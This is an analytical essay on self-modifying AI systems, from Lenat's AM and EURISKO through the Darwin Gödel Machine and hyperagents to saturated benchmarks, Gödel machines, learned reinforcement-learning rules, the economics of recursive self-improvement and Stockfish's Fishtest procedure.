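Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM explored elementary mathematics. It started with simple concepts about sets and created new ones by altering the code that defined the old ones. A collection of 243 rules of thumb, called heuristics, determined which changes it tried and which results it treated as interesting. AM reached new areas of mathematics this way, but it still relied on its original heuristics, which worked less well there. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for those areas.

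The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, so AM's successor, EURISKO, could create, change and test its own. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than expected. AM's small code changes had worked because its programming language, Lisp, is closely related to mathematics, so changing one useful concept often produced another. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one. Lenat therefore designed a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of parts, such as its conditions and its actions. Changing one part then usually produced a meaningful new heuristic. EURISKO's useful self-modification thus depended on a person first redesigning the language in which its heuristics were written.

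EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Most players built about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won the American tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. One heuristic from the first year, to prefer designs that are nearly extreme, still helped under the new rules.

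However, the game is not a clean test of self-modification on an unchanged task. EURISKO's new fleets fought its earlier ones, so its opponents improved, as in self-play. Lenat also reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that such successes relied heavily on the user to judge the results. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but this always caused bugs.

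Mathematics offers a fairer comparison, since EURISKO started from the same concepts as AM. In about 500 hours it considered 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was the kind of powerful rule specific to sets or numbers that AM had lacked. Lenat thought that mathematicians might have explored the area too thoroughly to leave much for such a program to find. If so, EURISKO may have lacked material rather than ways to change itself. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

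### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can propose sensible changes to ordinary program code, so researchers no longer need a special language like Lenat's. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that uses language models to rewrite its own scaffold. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it tests its changes on a benchmark instead.

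It starts with a single agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Then it repeats five steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model usually reads the record of one task that the parent failed, and proposes a general improvement. On one of the benchmarks, the researchers' own goals sometimes take the place of a failed task.
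3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and about 50 more if it does well enough. On one benchmark, the strongest agents attempt 200.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent with score $s$ and $c$ children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

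$$\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be picked. The search therefore favours agents that solve more tasks but keeps returning to those with few children.

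Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 50 used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
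| Polyglot | Full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The full Polyglot benchmark gives the more reliable estimate, because the system had selected its best agent partly for its score on the 50 tasks, and some of that score was probably luck.

Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the first agent had to view and replace whole files, while later ones could view a few lines and replace a specific piece of text. The changes also helped on tasks outside the search. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although no Polyglot task had influenced its design.

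Zhang and colleagues also put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents. The first agent then solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, no more than with the old model, while the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The first agent's scaffold seems to have kept it from using the better model. The evolved agent gained 9.5 points with the same scaffold, but this gain came from an outside redesign, since the agent could not change its own model.

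Two comparisons tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the first agent did all the editing, so later agents never edited themselves. The other had no archive, and each working child replaced its parent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reports best SWE-bench scores of 39% with the fixed editor and 23% without the archive, and the logs of these runs are public. With the fixed editor, the system still gained 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system. The archive appears to have mattered more than the improving editor, although each version ran only once per benchmark.

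### What the failed tasks contribute

Rong He found no evidence that the agent improves by studying a failure and correcting its cause. The system picks the failed task that prompts each edit at random, so if the failure guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) solved the task that had prompted them, compared with an average of 11.6% for the parent's other failures. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by 10 percentage points, the test would have had about a 96% chance of detecting the effect.

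The edits may still have been useful. The model that writes the proposals has instructions to keep them general, and the agent that implements them never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like that can help with every task, including tasks that did not prompt it.

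But most edits did little for the overall score. In the full SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6 others out of 58. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, and individual edits varied widely around it. Rong He then simulated runs in which edits had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. Keeping an archive and favouring the better agents was enough to produce rising scores:

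| Version | Actual best score | Typical simulated best | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The close match shows that the system could have improved mainly by trying many changes and building on those that happened to work. It does not prove that the real edits had no average benefit, because the simulations took their settings from the same runs. The ranges are wide enough that the full system's 11-point lead over the fixed editor could be due to chance.

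Self-editing had one clear advantage, which was that it produced working agents more often. In the SWE-bench run, 49% of attempts produced one, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. The fixed editor's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents moved further from its own design. When the agents edited themselves, the rate rose from 43% to 55%. On Polyglot, the gap was larger, at 75% against 23%. Self-editing therefore gave the search more candidates to choose from, but there was no sign that better agents made more helpful edits.

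### When a revision helps

Feedback can guide an edit more directly if the editor sees the failure. In another experiment, Rong He had a model with 4 billion parameters revise its own written instructions after seeing one of its wrong answers and the right one. It then solved that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other mistakes. Yet its overall score on 180 reasoning questions fell by 19 percentage points on average. The model often rewrote a line that kept its answers short and correctly formatted, and many answers then ran too long or no longer counted.

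The score rose by 5.4 points when the starting instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round results to the nearest ten. Such an error makes many answers wrong, so the benefit of fixing it can outweigh the damage an edit does elsewhere.

A follow-up experiment protected the answer format from editing and measured the results on held-out questions. The model revised its instructions in eight steps, keeping each revision that did not lower its score on a separate set of questions. It rewrote either all of the instructions or one section at a time. For comparison, Rong He used GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, with about the same number of test questions as the full rewrites. The table shows the average change in percentage points:

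| Starting instructions | Full rewrites | One section at a time | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted rounding rule | +14.5 | +13.3 | +14.4 |
| Without a planted error | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

All three methods removed the rounding rule and improved performance by about the same amount. Without a planted error, none of them helped on average, although the model still got many questions wrong. The model may have lacked the ability to answer them, or eight steps may have been too few to find a useful change.

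Rewriting can help even when the fault was not planted. Rong He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop by writing short programs, and it mistakenly compared amounts in dollars with prices in cents. Edits based on a relevant failure raised its score on held-out questions by 9.8 points, though the experiment restricted the edit to the part of the code that needed it.

These results fit the early progress of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its first agent was deliberately simple and had to replace whole files to edit them, a fault that could affect almost any task. An agent without such faults would have fewer easy improvements to make.

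### Better code or more attempts?

Some of the evolved coding agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from better design and how much from using more computation on each task.

A simple calculation shows that extra attempts could matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent. If it makes three attempts and always recognises a correct one, it solves

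$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

of the tasks. This is close to the 50% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached. But real tasks differ in difficulty. If half of them are impossible for the agent and it solves the others 40% of the time, it also starts at 20%, but three attempts bring it to only 39%. It would do worse still if it sometimes chose a wrong solution over a right one.

A fair test would give the first agent enough attempts per task to match the evolved agent's computation, and the same method of choosing between them. Neither of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues does this. Both change how the system searches for new agents, not how much computation an agent uses on a task. The 30-point gain is therefore good evidence that the system found better ways to use a frozen model, but weak evidence that the resulting agent is better than the first one when both use the same amount of computation.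 The comparison with GEPA did match the budgets, but it tested ways of revising instructions and did not include repeated attempts at the questions.

Learning to make several attempts is still self-modification, because the agent wrote the procedure into its own code. But if an engineer could have got the same result by setting the number of attempts to three, the agent's ability to rewrite itself was convenient but not necessary.

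### Making the editing procedure editable

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that turns past results into instructions for the next edit. This should matter most outside programming, because getting better at a task such as judging research papers does not automatically make an agent better at editing code.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on two such tasks in the same runs. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward formula that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The agents practised writing formulas that teach the robot to walk forwards, and in the final test they had to write one that teaches it to get its body as high as possible.

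Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table shows the median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed editing procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
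| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review greatly overstates the gain in skill. The first agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Most runs with a fixed editing procedure apparently never fixed the formatting problem, so their score is weak evidence of how well they could have judged papers.

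The formatting problem may have lowered the robot scores too. An agent that failed an initial check on either task did not go on to the full training set for both, and it got zero for the remaining tasks. An agent with a promising approach to robot rewards could therefore go unnoticed because it formatted its paper reviews badly.

The hand-customised version is the more demanding comparison. Its creators adapted the editing instructions to the two tasks, and its scores did not differ significantly from the hyperagents' scores, although a test with five runs per method could easily miss a real difference. Hyperagents almost always designed rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised version's rewards often only made it stand tall. Overall, hyperagents seem to have done about as well as a system that people had adapted to the tasks. In programming, where the original system already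 worked, hyperagents had no advantage, though their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

The hyperagents did improve the way they made improvements. Some added a record of past scores and a memory for notes about what had worked. According to one note, a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers and lowered its accuracy to 52%. The next revision brought back stricter criteria for rejection.

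Zhang and colleagues tested whether such changes made the hyperagents better improvers by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This resembles a test that Han and colleagues propose, in which an old and a new improver start from identical learners. The original improver and one from an earlier hyperagent run each spent 50 rounds trying to improve the same simple grading agent, which initially scored zero. The original improver typically made no progress, while the transferred one raised the score by 0.620. Transferring only the task-solving part of the earlier hyperagent raised the score by just 0.100, so most of the benefit came from the improver.

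This is some of the best evidence that a system can learn to improve itself more effectively. However, the grading agent also started at zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.620 may reflect skill at fixing that kind of problem. The advantage also shrank in longer runs of 200 rounds, in which both kinds of hyperagent could keep changing their editing procedures. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience clearly led to faster progress, but it is uncertain whether it raised the highest score the system could reach.

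The gains were smaller when the starting agent was already good. In another run, a transferred improver worked on ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Can self-modification replace harder problems?

These experiments show that a system can improve on a fixed task by changing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same benchmark and a frozen language model throughout, and nobody supplied harder problems as it improved. Its improvements also carried over to tasks it had not used during the search. This is evidence against the view that only harder challenges can keep a narrow system improving, but it is consistent with the claim that a system needs either harder challenges or self-modification, since these systems modified themselves.

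The experiments do not show whether self-modification can replace harder problems once a system has run out of useful ones, because none of them started with an agent that had mastered its tasks and then let it rewrite itself. The best SWE-bench agent still failed half of its tasks, so the benchmark contained many problems that could be used to test whether another edit helped, unlike the training sets on which language models had stopped learning because they got every answer right.

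Few of the runs were long enough to reveal a ceiling either. None lasted more than 200 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving. Progress seems to have been getting harder. In Rong He's analysis of the SWE-bench run, the average gain from an edit fell by 2.1 percentage points for every 10 generations of agents. The decline would be expected if early edits had fixed the most obvious faults, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show where the score would have levelled off.

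A direct test would start with several copies of an agent whose score had stopped rising. One copy could edit its scaffold but would keep the old problems, another would keep its scaffold and train on harder problems, and a third would continue as before. All of them would get the same amount of computation and take the same held-out test. The existing experiments compare different ways of self-modifying, so they don't show how much self-modification helps compared with harder problems.

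Self-modification and new tasks may also work better together. Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed set of tasks as a limit on their hyperagents and suggest generating new tasks that adapt to the agents' abilities. POET's walkers improved with new tasks of this kind while their learning rule stayed fixed. A hyperagent with a similar supply could change both its tasks and how it learns from them.

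## What limits self-modification when the tests stay the same?

The self-rewriting agents in the experiments so far still failed many of their benchmark tasks, so a better version could get a higher score. As an agent approaches a perfect score, there is less room for improvement to show. A self-modifying system can produce many different edits, most of them useless or harmful, and it has to choose which ones to keep. If it chooses by testing, and nearly every version passes the test, it can keep rewriting itself but can't tell which changes are improvements.

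Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that many benchmarks for agents that design learning algorithms include saturated problems, which offer little guidance for improving an agent.

### How many tasks does it take to judge an edit?

Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks of a certain kind, and an edit raises this to 92%. To check the edit, the system tries the old and the new version on $n$ independent tasks each. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their true success rates, the difference between the two scores has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

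$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its promising agents on about 60 tasks. With 60 tasks, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, more than twice the gain, and the better version would not score higher about 40% of the time. Each version would need about 1,600 tasks for the gain to be twice its standard error.

A two-point gain is actually easier to detect here than in the middle of the scale, where a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 5,000 tasks. But the gains themselves shrink near the ceiling. The table shows how many tasks are needed if each edit removes a fifth of the agent's failures:

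| Old score | New score | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 196 |
| 90% | 92% | 1,636 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 17,836 |
| 99.9% | 99.92% | 179,836 |

Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, judging an edit takes about ten times as much testing. The same problem arises in GRPO, where mistakes become too rare to learn from.

Comparing both versions on the same tasks requires fewer tasks, because only those on which the versions differ affect the comparison. If the edit repairs 3% of tasks and breaks 1%, about 400 tasks are enough instead of 1,600. But if the old version already solves every task in the test, no edit can raise its score. The test can still reveal edits that break tasks the system already solves.

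The system could also switch to another measure. Goldie and colleagues' task generator can score an algorithm by the time or energy it needs to reach a given level of performance. An agent with a perfect score could use such a measure to keep choosing faster versions of itself.

In games, the new version can play against the old one. Two equally strong versions each score 50%, however good they are, so the test does not saturate until play is close to perfect. A new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win 55% of its games to replace the training opponent, a rate two standard errors above 50% after about 400 games. The same test could be used on a rewritten program, although it would not reveal any blind spot that both versions share.

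### Edits that fit the test

Testing many edits creates another problem, because some will do well by luck. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 90% tries 100 edits that change nothing, and tests each on 60 tasks. If the results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one version solves 59 or more. A system that keeps the best version would then record a success rate of at least 98%, although its true rate is still 90%.

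Reusing the same tasks can also favour edits that really do raise the score, but only on those tasks. An agent might gain a rule that helps with one test problem but is useless elsewhere. Rerunning the test would not reveal this, because the rule would work every time.

Goldie and colleagues measured how the number of tasks affects such tuning. Their agent, which used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, had to design parts of machine-learning algorithms, such as the formula that measures a network's errors. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised the agent's instructions 30 times in response to its results. It worked with either a single task throughout or 5, 10 or 30 different ones. The researchers then gave the agent new tasks and tested its algorithms on datasets it had not seen:

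| Tasks used for tuning | Elo rating, familiar research areas | Elo rating, unfamiliar research areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

In familiar areas, the instructions tuned on 30 tasks were rated 102 points higher than those tuned on one, which corresponds to an expected score of 64% in direct comparisons. The lead was smaller in unfamiliar areas, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The instructions tuned on few tasks also contained more advice specific to those tasks. The ratings showed no such trend on the datasets the agent could use while designing its algorithms, so a team that looked only at those datasets would have missed the benefit of tuning on more tasks.

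This is evidence that more varied tests lead to more useful edits, but it does not show what happens when a test saturates, because the agent was still far from perfect. Also, a separate model wrote the edits, so the agent did not modify itself.

The generator can supply about 99 billion different tasks from 14 research areas, but 98% come from one area, reinforcement learning with several agents. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling evenly across areas. The generator can also make tasks harder by asking for more parts of an algorithm at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a working solution in 71% of attempts when it had to design one part, and in 41% when it had to design all of them. A self-modifying agent whose tests had become too easy could move on to such tasks, but it would be relying on harder challenges as well as self-modification.

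### Proof instead of testing

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that would use proofs instead of tests to decide when to rewrite itself. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its environment and the score it should maximise. While one part of the program works on the task, another part, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that making a particular change now leads to a higher expected score than keeping the current code, which could find a better change later. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine rewrites itself, and the new code can include a different proof searcher.

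A proof has no sampling error, so it can establish improvements that a test would miss. Suppose a program sorts numbers by inserting them one at a time into their place in a growing list. Sorting 1,000 numbers this way takes 499,500 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes at most 8,977. Mathematicians can prove that both methods always sort correctly and that merge sort has the lower maximum. A Gödel machine whose score rewarded worst-case speed could therefore switch to merge sort without testing either method.

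So the selection argument does not apply to every possible self-modifying system. But even a Gödel machine needs a goal it has not fully achieved. If its score counted only correct answers and it already answered everything correctly, it could not prove that any change would raise the score.

Nobody has made the design practical. Proofs for most useful edits would be far harder to find than proofs about sorting. To prove that new instructions help a coding agent, the machine would have to reason about billions of network weights and every kind of problem users might submit. The proof would also be only as reliable as the machine's description of its environment. Blind search for proofs is hopeless, since an alphabet of ten symbols gives $10^{50}$ strings of length 50. A program that checked a billion strings per second would need about $10^{41}$ seconds to check them all.

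Self-modification also has a limit in principle. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al.) proves that no program can determine, for every possible edit, whether it is an improvement. This is because an edit might make a system run another program before it gives a better answer. The edit helps only if that program eventually stops, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A Gödel machine could still make the changes it can prove to be good, but it would have to pass up any others.

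Later systems therefore went back to testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine did so, and so did the system in Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, in which language-model agents rewrite both an optimisation program and their own instructions. Each new program gets a score for how close it comes to the best possible solution. If it starts at $f^0$, ends at $f^T$ and the best value is $f^*$, the score on one problem is

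$$\frac{f^0-f^T}{f^0-f^*}.$$

A program that finds the best solution to every test problem scores 1, so this test can saturate too.

One way around this is to change the test along with the system. Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators together with its agents, in separate periods so that the scores don't shift too much. The new evaluators still have to measure what people care about, as Schaul's feedback condition requires.

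### Learning rules that depend on their training tasks

Some systems search for a better learning rule instead of better agent code. An outer loop trains agents with a candidate rule, then adjusts the rule according to how well they do on their tasks, so those tasks serve as the test.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for formulas that determine how an agent learns from experience. Their program kept 300 candidates, repeatedly altered one of the better ones and discarded the oldest. It tried about 20,000 formulas in three days. They report that searching with two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, gave better results than searching with the pole alone. They measured this on the training tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

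Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a neural network as the learning rule. They looked for network weights $\eta$ that satisfy

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}[G],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is an environment from the training mix, $\theta_0$ is an agent's starting weights and $G$ is the reward it earns by the end of its training. The best rule depends on the mix, because the formula averages over it. The formula also treats two rules as equally good if both bring every agent to the maximum reward in time, even if one would be better in a harder environment.

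The team trained the rule on toy problems, mostly simple grid worlds. It outperformed a standard human-designed method on most of these problems, and it also worked in some Atari games it had not been trained on. The researchers suggest that the rule had specialised in certain kinds of environment. That could be an advantage for a narrow system, which only has to learn one kind of task.

In a larger experiment, published in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a learning rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. They then added two collections of more challenging environments and trained a second rule, Disco103, on all 103 environments. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games that neither rule had been trained on. They found that the rules became stronger as the training environments became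 more numerous, varied and complex, and as the agents gathered more experience.

This supports the idea that the available tests limit how good a learning rule can become. But the move from 57 to 103 environments changed their number, variety and difficulty together, so it does not show whether harder environments were necessary, or that more training on the original 57 would have stopped helping. Humans designed the outer loop and it stayed fixed, so these systems could change how agents learn but not how the search for a new rule works.

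People also designed the environments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tried to replace these environments with 16 neural networks that have random settings. The experiment was small, and it is still unclear whether longer training with such environments would produce a competitive learning rule.

### A limit that chess never reaches

If a computer could consult an outside source that tells whether any given program will stop, it could solve problems that no ordinary program can. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks whether a system could get the same benefit by rewriting itself. Let $A$ be the outside source, and let $\mathcal{C}(A)$ be the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to $A$ can solve. Lu shows that a system cannot get outside this set by computing revisions to itself, even if it also rewrites the part that makes the revisions.

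Rewriting a program is itself a computation, so a single larger program could carry out all the revisions and then give the same answers as the final version. A fixed set of training data does not change this, because the larger program could contain the data from the start.

This limit does not affect chess. The game has a finite number of positions, so a simple program could in principle work out the result of every one by trying all continuations. It would need far more time and memory than is practical, but $\mathcal{C}(A)$ does not limit either. Questions about perfect chess play therefore belong to $\mathcal{C}(A)$ before any learning begins, and the theorem does not rule out any improvement from a beginner's program to a perfect one. The same is true of any finite benchmark, and Lu does not claim that practical improvement has a ceiling.

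Lu's results about choosing tests have more practical relevance. In one example, a learner has to identify a hidden rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number, depending only on the number's last three binary digits. Two of the possible rules are:

| Number | Binary | 1 if the last two digits differ | 1 if the third digit from the right is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
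| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

A learner with the wrong rule could pass the tests on 3, 5 and 6. Within the family of rules that Lu considers, the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5, so that test adds no information. Testing 1 instead of 6 would determine the rule for every number. An extra test is useful only if the remaining candidate rules can give different answers to it. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce a complete set of separating tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. If the two programs always agree, a search for a difference might never end.

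In Lu's experiments, steady results were a poor sign that learning was complete. A tenth of the inputs came from the full range, and the rest came from a narrower, more common set. In 32% of 600 trials, learners that stopped once their predictions had settled were still wrong on more than 2% of inputs. Similarly, a self-modifying system tested on a fixed benchmark with few rare cases could appear to have finished learning when it hasn't.

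Another experiment compared ways of choosing questions after a change in which inputs were common. During learning, a learner that could revise its questioning program was certain of the answers for 50% of inputs on average, compared with 9% for one whose program stayed frozen. But a simple fixed rule, which chose the most useful question for the current inputs, did better than both and used less computation than the self-revising learner.

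### Do gains compound?

Even with good tests, progress slows down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. It speeds up if a better system finds improvements fast enough to make up for this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this balance for AI research as a whole. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot A$ the pace at which it improves and $C$ the capability of AI systems. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computation if

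$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. The first term measures whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by only 0.6%, efficiency still grows, but at a falling percentage rate.

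Most narrow systems have no such loop. A Go program that plays better does not get better at writing Go programs, so the product is zero. A coding agent uses the skill it practises to edit itself, but Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine found no sign that better agents made more helpful edits.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research as a whole has reached the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since February 2025 is 9%. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, while the index rose by 16 points:

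$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09.$$

The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But the effect seems to have grown recently, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Compounding can also be temporary. Suppose a training process has two steps that take 10 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, but even eliminating the time it takes would leave 10. Cunningham and colleagues call periods of temporary compounding growth spurts, and also expect them where an algorithm is close to a natural limit. Code that uses its processor at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

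A scaffold around a frozen language model may have a similar limit, because rewriting the scaffold cannot improve the model. This could explain why hyperagents with earlier experience improved faster at first but had no clear lead after 200 rounds. The fixed set of grading problems may also have limited their progress, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

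## Where did the gains of long-lived narrow systems come from?

The experiments with self-modifying agents were too short to show how long gains can last. Chess programs and matrix multiplication algorithms kept improving for decades on tasks whose rules stayed the same, and their records show at least some of the causes.

### Ten years of Stockfish

AI Impacts found that the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008. These ratings reflect both better programs and faster machines, because the testers upgraded their computers over the years. In 2013, Katja Grace estimated that in several fields, including chess, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware.

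Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, allows a cleaner comparison, because anyone can run old and new versions on the same computer. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a tournament of very fast games between nine versions. These are four of the results:

| Version | Released | Elo points above version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | January 2016 | 0 |
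| 11 | January 2020 | 231 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 406 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 628 |

The large jump to version 12 came with a new way of judging positions. Until then, Stockfish had used a formula written by chess experts. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, an idea from shogi programs. According to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, they trained it on millions of positions to predict the value that a moderately deep search would give. In a test of 60,000 games, the network beat the handwritten formula by 93 Elo points.

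The network runs fast enough on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so Stockfish recalculates only part of it. When the developers turned this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the program searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost 68 points.

The size of Stockfish's jump depends on the test. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports about 130 points, while the fast tournament shows about 175. Stockfish was already gaining almost 60 points a year before it adopted the network, so the redesign sped up existing progress.

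Training data grew quickly afterwards. For Stockfish 14, the developers added billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. Version 18 used more than 100 billion such positions. In the announcement of version 19, the latest release, the developers report using hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, and a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. But they also changed the network's design and the search, and the announcements do not separate these effects.

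The independent tester Stefan Pohl runs slower games, with 30 minutes per side plus five seconds per move. In November 2026, he rated Stockfish 16 at 3,811, version 17 at 3,846, version 18 at 3,875 and version 19 at 3,905 (Pohl, 2026). That is a gain of 94 points in just over three years, or about 30 a year. The Stockfish 14 announcement reported a gain of about 80 points a year since 2016, but the openings, opponents and thinking times differed, so progress may not have slowed as much as these figures suggest. In Pohl's ratings, version 19 gained about as much in seven months as version 18 had in sixteen, although each rating has an error margin of several points.

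### How Stockfish accepts a change

Most changes to Stockfish affect its strength far too little to notice in a few games, so the project tests them on Fishtest, a public system in which volunteers' computers play the changed program against the current one. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the developers want to tell a useless change, which wins half of its decisive games, from a good one, which wins 55%. Each win is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely if the change is good, and each loss is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the test's running score is

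$$L = w\ln 1.1 + l\ln 0.9.$$

The change passes if $L$ reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. At the upper limit, the results are 19 times as likely if the change is good as if it is not, which keeps the risk of a wrong decision at about 5%. With 174 wins and 130 losses, $L$ is 2.89. One more win raises it to 2.98, so the change passes after 305 decisive games. A typical test of this kind takes about 530 games, but a change that wins 60% needs only about 200.

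Fishtest tests for much smaller gains. One change to the search, described in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025), passed after 62,496 short games and 400,470 longer ones. It won 102,068 of the longer games and lost 101,012, a lead of less than one Elo point. A program can therefore keep improving through changes that no human opponent would notice, provided that someone has the computing power to run enough games. The Stockfish 16 announcement says that Fishtest can use tens of thousands of processor cores.

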